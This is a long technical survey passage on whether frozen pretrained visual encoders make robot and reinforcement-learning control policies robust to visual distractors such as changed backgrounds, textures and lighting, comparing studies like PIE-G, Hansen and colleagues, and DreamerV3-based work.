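# Pretrained visual encoders and the robustness of control policies to visual distractors

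## What is a pretrained visual encoder, and what counts as a distractor?

A pretrained visual encoder is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of numbers (features), and learned to do this from other images before anyone used it on a robot. Suppose a robot arm with a camera on its wrist has learned to pick up household objects from a light wooden table, and then somebody swaps the table for a dark one. The old grasp would still work, since the object, the gripper and the physics are the same. Whether the arm still makes that grasp depends on how much it learned to rely on the look of the light wood. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this case, though their dark table also came with new objects in new positions.

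The rule by which a robot or simulated agent chooses its actions is its policy. For a policy that works from images one can write

a = π(f(o))

where o is the image, f the encoder, π the policy head and a the action, for instance a small movement of the gripper. Many systems add joint angles or several recent images to the input, which changes little here. Training from scratch starts both f and π at random weights and adjusts them together on data from the control task. With a pretrained f, engineers can go on adjusting its weights (fine-tuning) or hold them fixed. An encoder with fixed weights is frozen, and only π learns. It then computes the same features for the same image in every task, and training can change only the use that π makes of them.

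Frozen encoders became a standard choice for control largely through Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*. They froze off-the-shelf vision networks and trained policy heads on them in four simulated domains: indoor navigation, locomotion, a dexterous hand and a kitchen arm. None of the pretraining images came from the simulators. With 25 to 100 demonstrations per task outside navigation, every pretrained encoder beat both a frozen random network and an encoder trained from scratch. The best version, which combined features from three layers of one network, was competitive with policies that received the simulator's true state. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, later found that most of the advantage over training from scratch disappears when the from-scratch encoder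 trains on randomly shifted copies of its images. Parisi's main comparison ran the policies in the same environments that had supplied the demonstrations, so it measured learning from little data, not robustness to visual changes such as a new table.

### How the policy head learns

In behaviour cloning, a person or an expert program records demonstrations, and ordinary supervised learning trains the policy π to output an action close to the recorded one for each image. The recordings don't include the reasons for the actions, so π can learn to rely on any visible feature that correlates with them.

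Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with a reward. The agent acts and receives a reward rₜ at each time step t. Training raises the expected return, where the return is the sum of γᵗrₜ over time and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model-free agent learns from this experience which actions to take, usually using a value function that estimates the expected return after each action.

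A model-based agent also learns to predict what happens next. In DreamerV3, the algorithm Jones and colleagues used, a world model predicts the next internal state and its reward, and the policy trains on sequences the world model generates. The encoder feeds the world model, so the encoder's features have to be useful for predicting rewards and future states as well as for choosing actions.

### What each family of encoder trains on

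The pretraining objective decides which differences between images survive in the features. None of the objectives below involves a robot's actions.

Supervised classification is the oldest pretraining method. A network receives one of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Training raises the probability of the correct label. Engineers then discard the final classifying layer and keep the rest as the encoder. The objective rewards features that separate categories. A mug should get the same label whether it is seen from the left or the right, so the objective doesn't reward recording which way the handle points.

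Contrastive learning needs no labels. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced a widely used version, MoCo. It makes two altered copies of each photograph by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and conversion to grey, and minimises

L = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here q is the feature vector of one copy, and k₊ is the feature vector of the other. The sum runs over k₊ and the vectors of many other photographs, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when q is more similar to k₊ than to the other vectors. Features that change with colour or framing raise the loss, so MoCo directly trains the encoder to tolerate changes in both.

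Parisi and colleagues retrained MoCo with one type of image alteration at a time. Cropping alone gave features at least as good as those from the full set of alterations, while colour changes alone did clearly worse in three of the four domains. Tolerance to colour changes therefore helped little in scenes with their usual colours, but these results leave open how much it helps when the lighting changes.

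Self-distillation trains one network to match another's output, without comparing different photographs. In DINO (2021), a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of one image, and training moves the student's output distribution p_s towards the teacher's p_t by minimising −Σ p_t log p_s. The teacher is a running average of the student's past weights. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second loss that trains the student to match the teacher's output for individual image patches hidden from the student. Its training set was 142 million images selected from a pool of 1.2 billion. The patch loss favours local detail, which matters for grasping. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method to 7 billion parameters and added a training phase that stops the patch features from degrading in long runs. The attention of such networks often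 traces the outlines of objects without any labelled outlines in training, which researchers call emergent segmentation.

Masked reconstruction trains an encoder by hiding parts of an image and predicting their pixels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides 75% of an image's patches at random. The encoder processes the visible patches, a small decoder predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. The decoder is discarded after training. A hidden patch of wall counts as much in this loss as a hidden patch of a mug, so the features have to carry information about the wall too. Two encoders made for robots, MVP and VC-1, use the same objective on different images. MVP trained on about 700,000 frames of people handling objects. VC-1, from *Where are we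 in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues), trained on ImageNet and frames from over 4,000 hours of first-person video.

Image-text matching methods learn from captions. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), has one encoder for images and one for text, and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), instead classifies each pairing separately as true or false, which makes training more efficient and works better in small batches. Both methods reward encoding what captions tend to mention. A caption may well name a mug on a table,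 but it is unlikely to give the mug's position to the centimetre. Oquab and colleagues argue more generally that pixel-level information may not surface under this kind of supervision.

Training on video lets an encoder also learn from how scenes change over time. R3M, which trained on 3,500 hours of video of people's everyday activities, combines three terms, according to Hansen and colleagues' summary. One gives frames close together in time more similar features than frames far apart, another ties the features to a text description of the clip, and a penalty pushes many features to zero. R3M's designers intended the penalty to keep out irrelevant content such as backgrounds. Frames from one clip largely share a background, so the background helps little in telling early frames from late ones, though this is less true when the camera is worn on the head. VIP (2022) trains features so that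 the distance between the current frame and a goal frame estimates how much of the task remains. V-JEPA 2 (2025) hides parts of a video and predicts their features instead of their pixels, so the network doesn't have to reproduce details such as the exact grain of a table. According to Siméoni and colleagues, predicting features instead of pixels gives more powerful and higher-level features in still images.

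### A formal definition of a distractor

Informally, a distractor is anything visible that can change without changing the right action. Reinforcement learning theory makes this idea exact. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) defines a block MDP, in which the agent receives an observation o drawn from q(o|s) instead of the state s itself. Each possible observation belongs to exactly one state, so a perfect decoder from images to states exists, though it may be unknown.

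Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, extended this to a family of environments that share the states, the actions, p and R, but where each environment e has its own function q_e for rendering a state as an image. A distractor is then anything that differs between the images that q_e and q_e′ render for the same state s. In their example of a dishwashing robot, new wallpaper in the kitchen changes every image but not the task. Since only the rendering differs, the same policy can be optimal in every environment, as *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains for changing backgrounds.

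For a policy of the form π(f(o)) the requirement is easy to write down. If o_e and o_e′ show the same state in two environments, a fully robust policy has

π(f(o_e)) = π(f(o_e′))

A policy can be robust to a distractor in two ways. The encoder can give both images the same features, f(o_e) = f(o_e′), so the difference between them cannot affect any policy head. Or the features can differ, and the head can ignore the part that differs. An invariant encoder is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

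A policy fails the requirement when it relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right action in training but doesn't determine it. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward comes from moving right. The agent's decisions depended heavily on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which change as the level goes on. The clouds also affected its decisions, because they scroll backwards as Sonic advances. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input still reached the target reward on the training levels. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the mean reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

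The basic definition is too strict because it treats the irrelevant part of an image as new noise at every step, while those clouds, or a television in the background, have their own motion. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a distractor have its own dynamics, which may differ between environments and even depend on the state, as long as they don't affect the expected reward.

Many shifts that researchers test fall outside the definition of a distractor. Thick fog can hide the state itself, so that one image fits several states. A stray box may block the gripper's path, which changes the right action. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for large robot policies, tests these two problems separately for the openness of a container and the pose of an object. Performance dropped severely when these properties changed, and much less when they stayed the same but were harder to see. A robustness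 score that combines both kinds of test can make difficulty with a new physical situation look like difficulty with vision.

### Kinds of shift, familiar and unfamiliar

The most common tests in simulation alter the background. Hansen and colleagues randomly recoloured the agent, the floor and the backdrop, and in another test played unrelated video behind the agent. The hardest video setting in this benchmark also removes the visible ground. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses the same setting.

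Work on robot arms more often varies textures and lighting. *RAFT* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies built from a pretrained model of images and text. Its tests replace the textures of the table and scene, and separately change the number, position and intensity of the lights. Another test swaps the object the robot must grasp, which is not a distractor by the definition above because the object is part of the task.

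*Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tested a real robot with a red book and a multicoloured toy tower placed at random in the work area. Other trials either added a bulb that cast shadows or dimmed the lights. Success can change because the policy head fails even when the encoder works well, or because a book within the arm's reach gets in its way, so the paper is too quick to attribute any change to the visual representation.

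How the test scenes relate to the training scenes matters at least as much as what changes in them. In a familiar shift, a factor that varied during training takes new values at test. For example, *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) trains with one set of table textures and tests with a held-out set. In an unfamiliar shift, which Jones and colleagues call "hard", the factor never varied during training. *RAFT* tests changes in factors that did not vary in its demonstrations.

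The two put different demands on a policy. If the training tables come in twenty colours, a policy that relies on one colour fails on the other nineteen, and training corrects it. If every training table is light wood, relying on light wood causes no errors in training, so the task data can't correct it. Any protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, artificial alterations of the training images, or the encoder's pretraining. "Unfamiliar" also means unfamiliar relative to the task data used to train the policy. A web-trained encoder has very likely processed many photographs of dark tables, and a vision-language-action model's earlier robot data may have included other lighting.

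### Measuring robustness

Most studies report a score J, either the share of attempts that succeed or the average return, once in scenes like those of training and once in shifted scenes. The relative drop combines the two:

(J_train − J_shift) / J_train

The figure is convenient but easy to misread. The first two rows below describe invented agents, and the other two give results from *RAFT* on opening a drawer, before and after a change of textures.

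| Policy | Success, original scene | Success, shifted scene | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent A | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Invented agent B | 40% | 36% | 10% |
| *RAFT* | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 29% | 15% | 48% |

Agent B has by far the smaller drop, but A is still the better choice for anyone who needs the job done in the shifted scene. An agent that always fails would have no drop at all. Measuring the drop in percentage points doesn't solve this problem. In the drawer task, plain fine-tuning lost 14 points and the *RAFT* policy lost 16, so plain fine-tuning looks slightly more robust by that measure, although it ends up with about half the RAFT policy's success rate. Song and colleagues' "generalization gap", the average return on the training environments minus the average over the whole population of environments, has the same weakness because it is also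 a difference. The drop gives some indication of how much a policy depends on appearance, but only when read alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

Another difficulty is that the zero point of returns is arbitrary, so adding a constant reward to every step shrinks the relative drop without changing behaviour. To correct for this, Jones and colleagues subtract the return of an agent that acts at random, then divide by the difference between the theoretical maximum and that random return. Random behaviour then scores 0 and perfect behaviour scores 1, so a relative drop of more than 100% means that the agent does worse than random in the new scene.

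Small samples make all these figures imprecise. Hansen and colleagues ran 20 trials per task with each method on their real robot, which is typical in this field. At a true success rate of 50%, 20 trials give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two encoders may be due to chance.

### The hope and the worry

People use pretrained encoders in the hope that the features already have the invariance that a policy can't learn from a narrow set of training scenes. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that a network with priors from a wide range of real images may pick out the main components of a scene however its appearance changes. Siméoni and colleagues likewise list robustness to input shifts among the properties of self-supervised encoders. The worry is that these features were chosen for another purpose. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) warns that pretrained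 representations also encode a broad range of irrelevant scene information, which leaves the policy vulnerable to distractors. Parisi and colleagues point out that the features may also leave out information the policy needs, since features that stay the same when an object turns are useful for recognition, but a robot has to know the object's orientation to grasp it.

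## Do frozen image features protect model-free agents from new backgrounds?

*RRL* (Shah and Kumar, 2021) was an early test of frozen image features in reinforcement learning. Its frozen encoder, a ResNet-34 convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, turned each camera image into 512 numbers. The policy received these numbers together with joint readings from a simulated robot hand, which had to hammer a nail, open a door, reposition a pen or move an object to a target. Training began with behaviour cloning on 25 demonstrations and continued with a model-free algorithm that gave the demonstrations less and less weight. The trained policies often performed nearly as well as an agent that received the simulator's true state.

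Shah and Kumar then changed the scenes without retraining the policies. They moved or turned the light, recoloured parts such as the door handle and the hammer, or added an object of random shape, size, colour and position. They compared the policies with FERM, which also combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning but learns its encoder on the task itself. Averaged over 75 attempts, the policies with frozen features did better than FERM's under every change and lost less of their performance.

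This is weak evidence about the encoder, because the two methods differ in much more than their features. FERM uses another learning algorithm, and it failed completely at moving the object even in the original scene, although Shah and Kumar tried over 30 configurations per task. A policy that has only partly learned a task may fail after a small disturbance, whatever features it uses. In another experiment, they changed only the encoder, replacing the ResNet with a network trained on a million images of the tasks. The ResNet did much better, but that experiment measured learning in the original scenes, not robustness to new backgrounds.

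The same recipe did badly on the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a standard set of simulated tasks with simple graphics. On Walker Walk, where a two-legged figure has to walk forwards, an agent with frozen ResNet-34 features reached a return of 148 after 500,000 steps. RAD, an agent that learns its own encoder from augmented (artificially altered) images, reached 918. Neither test included distractors. Shah and Kumar attributed the result to a large gap between the suite and the real world, and criticised the field for relying on such benchmarks.

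### PIE-G, step by step

The most common test of new backgrounds, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, is nevertheless built on this suite. Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang introduced it in 2021. An agent trains in the suite's original scenes, which never vary in appearance, and is then tested without further training in scenes with random colours or background videos, as in the work of Hansen and colleagues already discussed. The "video easy" setting leaves the ground visible, while "video hard" removes it and uses more complicated videos that switch quickly. The return for an episode lies between 0 and 1,000.

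Yuan and colleagues got frozen ImageNet features to work here with a method called PIE-G. The last two of its four parts matter a good deal for interpreting the results.

The encoder is an off-the-shelf ResNet-18 with frozen weights. Its convolutional layers form four groups, and PIE-G uses the output of the second group ("layer 2") instead of the final features. This output is a set of small feature maps that preserve where things are in the image. PIE-G encodes each of the three most recent frames separately, combines the results and passes them through one trainable layer to the policy.

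The learning algorithm is DrQ-v2, a model-free method for continuous actions. It trains two networks to estimate the return after an action and uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. The policy learns to choose actions for which that lower estimate is high. DrQ-v2 also randomly shifts its training images by a few pixels.

Third comes batch normalisation (BatchNorm), an operation inside the ResNet that rescales each feature channel:

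x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation. Normally a network uses the values of μ and σ from training when it is tested. PIE-G computes them afresh from the test images. To see why this could help, suppose a new scene turns every value x in a channel into ax + b, with a positive. The mean becomes aμ + b, the standard deviation becomes aσ, and x̂ comes out exactly as before. A moving video won't alter a channel so evenly, so the correction can only be partial. It also means that "frozen" needs a qualification in this case. The weights are fixed, but the features of an image depend on what other images the agent has recently received.

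The fourth part is strong augmentation. During training PIE-G blends each observation o with an unrelated picture I,

o′ = αo + (1 − α)I

and adds a second term to the loss for the value estimates:

L = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(o′, a) − y)²

The target y comes from the clean images, so the agent learns to give an action the same value whether or not a stray picture is mixed into the view. This trains the later layers to ignore the part of the features that changes. It cannot make the ResNet's features more invariant, because gradients stop before they reach the encoder.

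The table gives average returns on the video backgrounds. DrQ-v2 and SVEA learn their encoders from scratch. DrQ-v2 uses only the small random shifts, while SVEA uses strong augmentation with an extra loss term of the kind PIE-G borrows.

| Task | DrQ-v2, hard | SVEA, hard | PIE-G, hard | SVEA, easy | PIE-G, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 130 | 393 | 401 | 782 | 587 |
| Walker Stand | 151 | 834 | 852 | 961 | 957 |
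| Walker Walk | 34 | 377 | 600 | 819 | 871 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 97 | 403 | 786 | 871 | 922 |
| Cheetah Run | 23 | 105 | 154 | 249 | 287 |
| Finger Spin | 21 | 335 | 762 | 808 | 837 |
| Mean | 76 | 408 | 593 | 748 | 744 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 55% on the hard videos, based on the percentage gains for six tasks, which range from 2% on Cartpole Swingup to 127% on Finger Spin. Comparing mean returns across the tasks instead gives a gain of 45%. The leads on Cartpole Swingup and Walker Stand are well within the spread between runs, so the benefit comes from the other four tasks, where it is large.

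PIE-G loses its average advantage on the easy videos, where it is slightly ahead on four tasks and far behind on Cartpole Swingup. An encoder trained from scratch with strong augmentation evidently handles a video behind the agent about as well as a pretrained one, at least while the floor stays visible. Results with random colours are also close. On Walker Walk, PIE-G scores 884, compared with 760 for SVEA and 823 for TLDA, another augmentation method, but on Cartpole Swingup it scores 749 to SVEA's 837.

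Yuan and colleagues also compared the features directly. They gave each encoder two images of the Walker in the same pose against different backgrounds and subtracted one set of normalised feature maps from the other. The average difference was 50.9% smaller for PIE-G than for SVEA. The pretrained features therefore vary less with the background, but the policy head still has to be robust to a sizeable difference.

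PIE-G's advantage over SVEA depended on the background texture. In a task where a robot arm closes a drawer, PIE-G succeeded in 95% of attempts in front of a metal texture, compared with 69% for SVEA and 46% for DrQ-v2. In front of a blanket texture, PIE-G succeeded in 71% of attempts and SVEA in 72%.

### How much of the gain comes from pretraining?

In the appendix to PIE-G, Yuan and colleagues rebuilt Shah and Kumar's method on top of DrQ-v2, so that it and PIE-G both used the same learning algorithm and a frozen ResNet trained on ImageNet. The rebuilt agent scored 46 on Walker Walk, 29 on Cheetah Run and 154 on Walker Stand, against 600, 154 and 856 for PIE-G. Plain DrQ-v2 trained from scratch scored nearly the same as the rebuilt agent, with 34, 23 and 151, so ImageNet pretraining on its own barely improved the scores on these tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute PIE-G's higher scores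 to the choice of layer and the treatment of BatchNorm. They don't say whether the rebuilt agent also trained with blended images.

The choice of layer has a large effect. On Walker Walk the agent scored 840 with features from layer 1, 884 with layer 2, 845 with layer 3 and only 306 with layer 4. Yuan and colleagues' pictures of the feature maps suggest why: layer 2 preserves most of the Walker's outline, while the later maps are very abstract. Classification doesn't require the position of a leg, which the agent needs in order to walk. Lost robustness does not fully explain the fall to 306, because agents with late-layer features also learned more slowly in the original scenes, where Shah and Kumar's agent had already scored only 148 with final-layer features. The layer comparison also appears to test recolouring rather than video, since the 884 for layer 2 matches PIE-G's score with random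 colours.

The effect of BatchNorm is harder to assess. Yuan and colleagues plot an improvement from recomputing its statistics in the most difficult settings, but they did not do the same for SVEA and DrQ-v2. Testing a network trained from scratch, with blended training images and recomputed BatchNorm statistics, would show how much of the robustness comes from pretraining.

A task in which a robot arm reaches for a toy brick gives better evidence about the role of augmentation. Yuan and colleagues left out the blended images there because they slowed learning, so neither agent had strong augmentation. PIE-G and DrQ-v2 had similar returns in the training scene, 199 and 204. With the arm recoloured, PIE-G still reached 122, while DrQ-v2 fell to 29. With a recoloured platform the returns were 96 and 1.5, and with both changes they were 44 and 0.8. Since the agents performed similarly in the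 training scene, something in PIE-G's encoder must explain the difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from those of BatchNorm and network size, but it is the best evidence in the paper that the features themselves help. Even so, PIE-G lost 78% of its return when both colours changed.

In its survey of earlier work, *VIGOR* (2026), a later paper on model-based agents, describes PIE-G as bypassing the need for augmentation. That is accurate for the brick task, but PIE-G needed augmentation to get the video results that made it known.

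Encoders trained on different data performed fairly similarly, except for one trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, which did worse. On the hard videos, agents scored 600 on Walker Walk with the ImageNet encoder, 615 with CLIP and 441 with the Ego4D encoder. On Finger Spin they scored 762, 676 and 515. A MoCo encoder, trained without ImageNet's labels, matched the supervised ImageNet encoder on all three tasks where Yuan and colleagues tested it. They attribute the weaker Ego4D results to the first-person camera. That may be right, but the Ego4D encoder, R3M, also had a different training objective.

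Yuan and colleagues call the Ego4D results comparable with those of the best earlier methods, but their table comparing the datasets appears to contain a copying error. It lists SVEA's score on Walker Stand as 441, while their main results list it as 834. If 834 is correct, the Ego4D encoder (647) is clearly worse than SVEA on that task. The encoder scores about the same as SVEA on Cheetah Run and higher on the other two tasks.

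### A small network trained from scratch

Hansen and colleagues, including Yuan and Huazhe Xu from the PIE-G team, ran the study that most directly disputes the benefit of frozen encoders. They compared a convolutional network of four to six layers, trained from scratch with augmentation, with three frozen encoders: MVP, R3M and PVR (the multi-layer MoCo encoder of Parisi and colleagues). The 17 tasks covered DMControl, a dexterous hand, simulated robot arms and a real arm. They trained some policies by behaviour cloning and others with DrQ-v2 or PPO, another common model-free algorithm. They ran the pretrained encoders under the settings their designers had chosen in the original papers.

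For robustness they used four DMControl tasks with the random colours and the easy videos. The from-scratch network trained with one of two strong augmentations. Colour jitter randomly changes the colours of the training images, and random overlay blends in unrelated pictures, as PIE-G does. The exact figures are for behaviour cloning and give the mean normalised return:

| Test scene | From scratch, colour jitter | From scratch, random overlay | Best frozen encoder |
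|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 53.1 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| Video background | 33.0 | 46.6 | 9.2 |

In the original scenes, the two approaches had performed similarly. Averaged over the same four tasks, the best frozen encoder for each task had a return of 716, and the from-scratch network with random shifts had 694. The large gap on video backgrounds is therefore due to the change of scene, not poor learning. Hansen and colleagues report their reinforcement learning agents' scores only as a plot, from which they also conclude that training from scratch with strong augmentation is surprisingly robust compared with using frozen encoders.

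Each augmentation did best on the test it resembles, with colour jitter winning on random colours and overlay winning on video. Augmentation turns an unfamiliar kind of shift into a more or less familiar one, but the person who picks it has to guess correctly what will change. A pretrained encoder is supposed to help when nobody has predicted the change. The table shows that a well-chosen augmentation beats these frozen encoders, but it doesn't show what happens under a change that the augmentations weren't chosen for.

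The comparison between encoders is also confounded. PVR's pretraining included colour jitter, while MVP's used only cropping and flipping and R3M's only cropping. MVP and R3M were no more robust than the from-scratch network without jitter, and PVR was more robust. Hansen and colleagues attribute this difference to colour jitter in pretraining, but PVR also differs from the other two in three ways: it trained on ImageNet, used a contrastive objective on single images, and combines several layers. Any of these could account for its lead. Isolating the effect of jitter would require training the same encoder on the same data with and without it.

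Hansen and colleagues added colour jitter while training a policy on top of a frozen encoder and found it ineffective. PIE-G, however, trains its policy on blended images passed through a frozen encoder and does well. A difference in features could explain both results. A policy head can learn to ignore an overlaid picture only when the features keep it separate from the robot, and PIE-G's layer-2 maps probably do this better than a single vector from the end of the network. PIE-G also recomputes BatchNorm at test time and learns by trial and error, whereas Hansen and colleagues' exact figures come from policies that imitate demonstrations. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

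Hansen and colleagues were reluctant to draw a general conclusion about pretraining from their result. They conjecture that current benchmarks are poorly suited to showing its benefits, because most began as tasks for agents that receive the true state and so demand little visual generalisation. With a plain floor and a single robot, a small network can learn all the vision the task needs. This reasonably explains why the approaches performed similarly in the original scenes, but it doesn't explain the robustness results, because the recoloured and video scenes do demand visual generalisation and the frozen encoders fell further behind there. Their second conjecture fits those results better. The encoders were trained on photographs and real video but tested on simulated images, so their features may be poorly suited to both the original and the altered scenes. Hansen and colleagues call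 this the real-to-sim gap, and Shah and Kumar had made a similar point about DMControl two years earlier. Fine-tuning on task data narrowed the gap in some of Hansen and colleagues' experiments.

### Whether the encoder has met the change before

If the gap between pretraining images and test images is the problem, it should help to know exactly what an encoder has trained on. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, arranged this by pretraining encoders on images of the robot's own scene. A robot finger with three joints had to reach a cube in a bowl, or push it to a goal. The researchers trained 240 encoders and, on top of them, 11,520 policies with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm. All the encoders were frozen variational autoencoders, which compress an image x into a few numbers z (ten in this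 study) and reconstruct it from them. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by β, keeps the encoder's distribution over z close to a simple fixed one.

The encoders trained on cubes of eight colours, and the policies on only four of those. A test cube could therefore have a colour from policy training, a colour new to the policy but not to the encoder, or a colour new to both. The researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere, a shape no encoder had trained on, and ran some policies on the real robot.

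Policies with higher training rewards also tended to earn higher rewards in the new scenes if the encoder had trained on the colour, but training reward had no predictive value for colours new to the encoder. The sphere experiments also changed the object's shape. When the sphere had one of the policy's training colours, every tested policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. More than 98.5% did so with colours that only the encoder had seen in training, and almost 70% with colours new to both.

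The policies had trained only in simulation, but they transferred to the real robot better than Träuble and colleagues had expected. Of 50 selected policies, about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. The selection matters because the researchers chose policies whose encoders had scored well on a preliminary test that needed little compute. They trained a small network to predict the cube's position and other properties from the features, then measured its error on images of the new kind. Encoders that scored well tended to give robust policies, both in simulation and on the robot. Adding noise to the images during encoder training also helped with the harder shifts. Disentanglement, which means giving each property of the scene its own number in z, did not help once the researchers accounted for how much information the features contained.

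The study has no direct evidence on backgrounds. Its simulated tests changed only the object, and its encoders had trained on thousands of images of the same bowl and finger, which is very different from training on web photographs. It also had no agent trained from scratch for comparison, so the results can't show that pretraining made the policies more robust. They do suggest a way to think about the disagreement over PIE-G, which is that a frozen encoder can be expected to help with changes its training covered. ImageNet covers a wide range of surfaces and lighting, but it is unclear whether that range includes images like a simulated stick figure in front of a film clip.

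### Results from 2026

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) tests newer encoders in more realistic scenes. In simulated houses whose materials, lighting and objects all changed after training, PPO agents found their goal in 66% of attempts with a frozen DINOv2, 29% with an encoder trained from scratch and 26% with a frozen MAE. The DINOv2 agent had no augmentation to prepare it for any of these changes, so its lead is clearer evidence for pretraining than PIE-G's video scores. The MAE result shows that not every large frozen encoder gives this advantage.

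Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. They trained with PPO on frozen DINOv3 features. During training, they varied the textures, lighting and camera position, and replaced the simulated background with natural photographs from a set of about 27,000. The policies had therefore already trained with many different backgrounds before they were tested on the real table. Across three tasks, they succeeded in 81% of real attempts on average. The main comparison, a policy trained to imitate a teacher with access to the true state, reached 51%. Both used the same frozen encoder, so this difference comes from the learning method and isn't evidence for or against pretraining.

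Their comparison of encoders is more relevant. On a task that requires the arm to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, they tried seven frozen encoders in simulation and ran the best three on the real arm, 30 times each:

| Frozen encoder | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small vision transformer | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| DINOv3, convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) | 73.4% | 3.3% |
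| SigLIP 2, vision transformer | 73.2% | 10.0% |

The encoders' success rates differed by nine points in simulation and by more than fifty on the robot. With 30 trials each, chance can't explain a gap of 20 successes against one and three. The first two encoders both come from DINOv3, so a good pretraining method doesn't guarantee transfer, even with randomised backgrounds and lighting. Marangola and colleagues had to add position information to the convolutional network's features by hand, which may have caused some of the failures. The real robot's physics also differs from the simulation's, so some failures may not be due to vision.

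These results strengthen the case for some frozen encoders, DINOv2 in particular, but make it harder to generalize about frozen encoders as a group. In 2025, Jones and colleagues wrote, as a settled point, that pretrained vision models improve robustness in model-free reinforcement learning. They were drawing a contrast with model-based agents, in which earlier work had found the same kind of encoder ineffective. Their claim holds for PIE-G on the hard videos and for DINOv2 in the simulated houses, but not for MVP and R3M in Hansen and colleagues' tests or for MAE in the houses.

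## Why do results for model-based agents conflict?

Two studies gave DINOv2 and CLIP features to the same model-based algorithm, DreamerV3, and reached opposite conclusions. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents usually generalized better to new visual conditions when they learned their encoder from scratch. Jones and colleagues found that the performance of from-scratch agents collapsed when the table or the weather changed, while agents with frozen or lightly fine-tuned encoders kept much of their performance. The studies probably disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of visual change, but they also connected the encoder to the agent in slightly different ways.

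### Where the features go

DreamerV3 summarises the past in a recurrent state hₜ. The encoder turns the current image oₜ into features xₜ, and a small trained layer combines xₜ with hₜ to produce a latent state zₜ. A dynamics model has to predict zₜ from hₜ alone, without the image, and training penalises the difference between the two distributions:

KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) )

Two more networks take hₜ and zₜ as input. One predicts the reward, and the other, the decoder, reconstructs the observation.

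TD-MPC2, the other algorithm in these studies, has no decoder. It computes zₜ = e(xₜ) and learns to predict the next latent state and the reward:

ẑₜ₊₁ = d(zₜ, aₜ),  r̂ₜ = R(zₜ, aₜ)

To choose an action, the agent tries many short action sequences in its model, scores them by predicted reward and value, and carries out the beginning of the best one before planning again.

Schneider and colleagues put a frozen encoder g in front of both TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, so that xₜ = g(oₜ), and trained a single linear layer to map xₜ into the latent state. TD-MPC2 received the feature vectors of the last three frames together. DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed xₜ instead of the image. Anything g discarded was therefore absent from the agent's input and from its reconstruction target.

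This matters for the reward predictor. If the encoder gives the same features to two states with different rewards, no later layer can separate them. For a predictor that receives only x, the mean squared error can't go below

E[ Var(r | x) ]

that is, the variance in reward that remains once x is known. Suppose the features are identical for a pendulum that is almost upright (reward 1) and one that has tilted slightly too far (reward 0), and both occur equally often. The best available guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Earlier frames can help, since hₜ carries some of their information, but only if the encoder preserved the angle in those frames.

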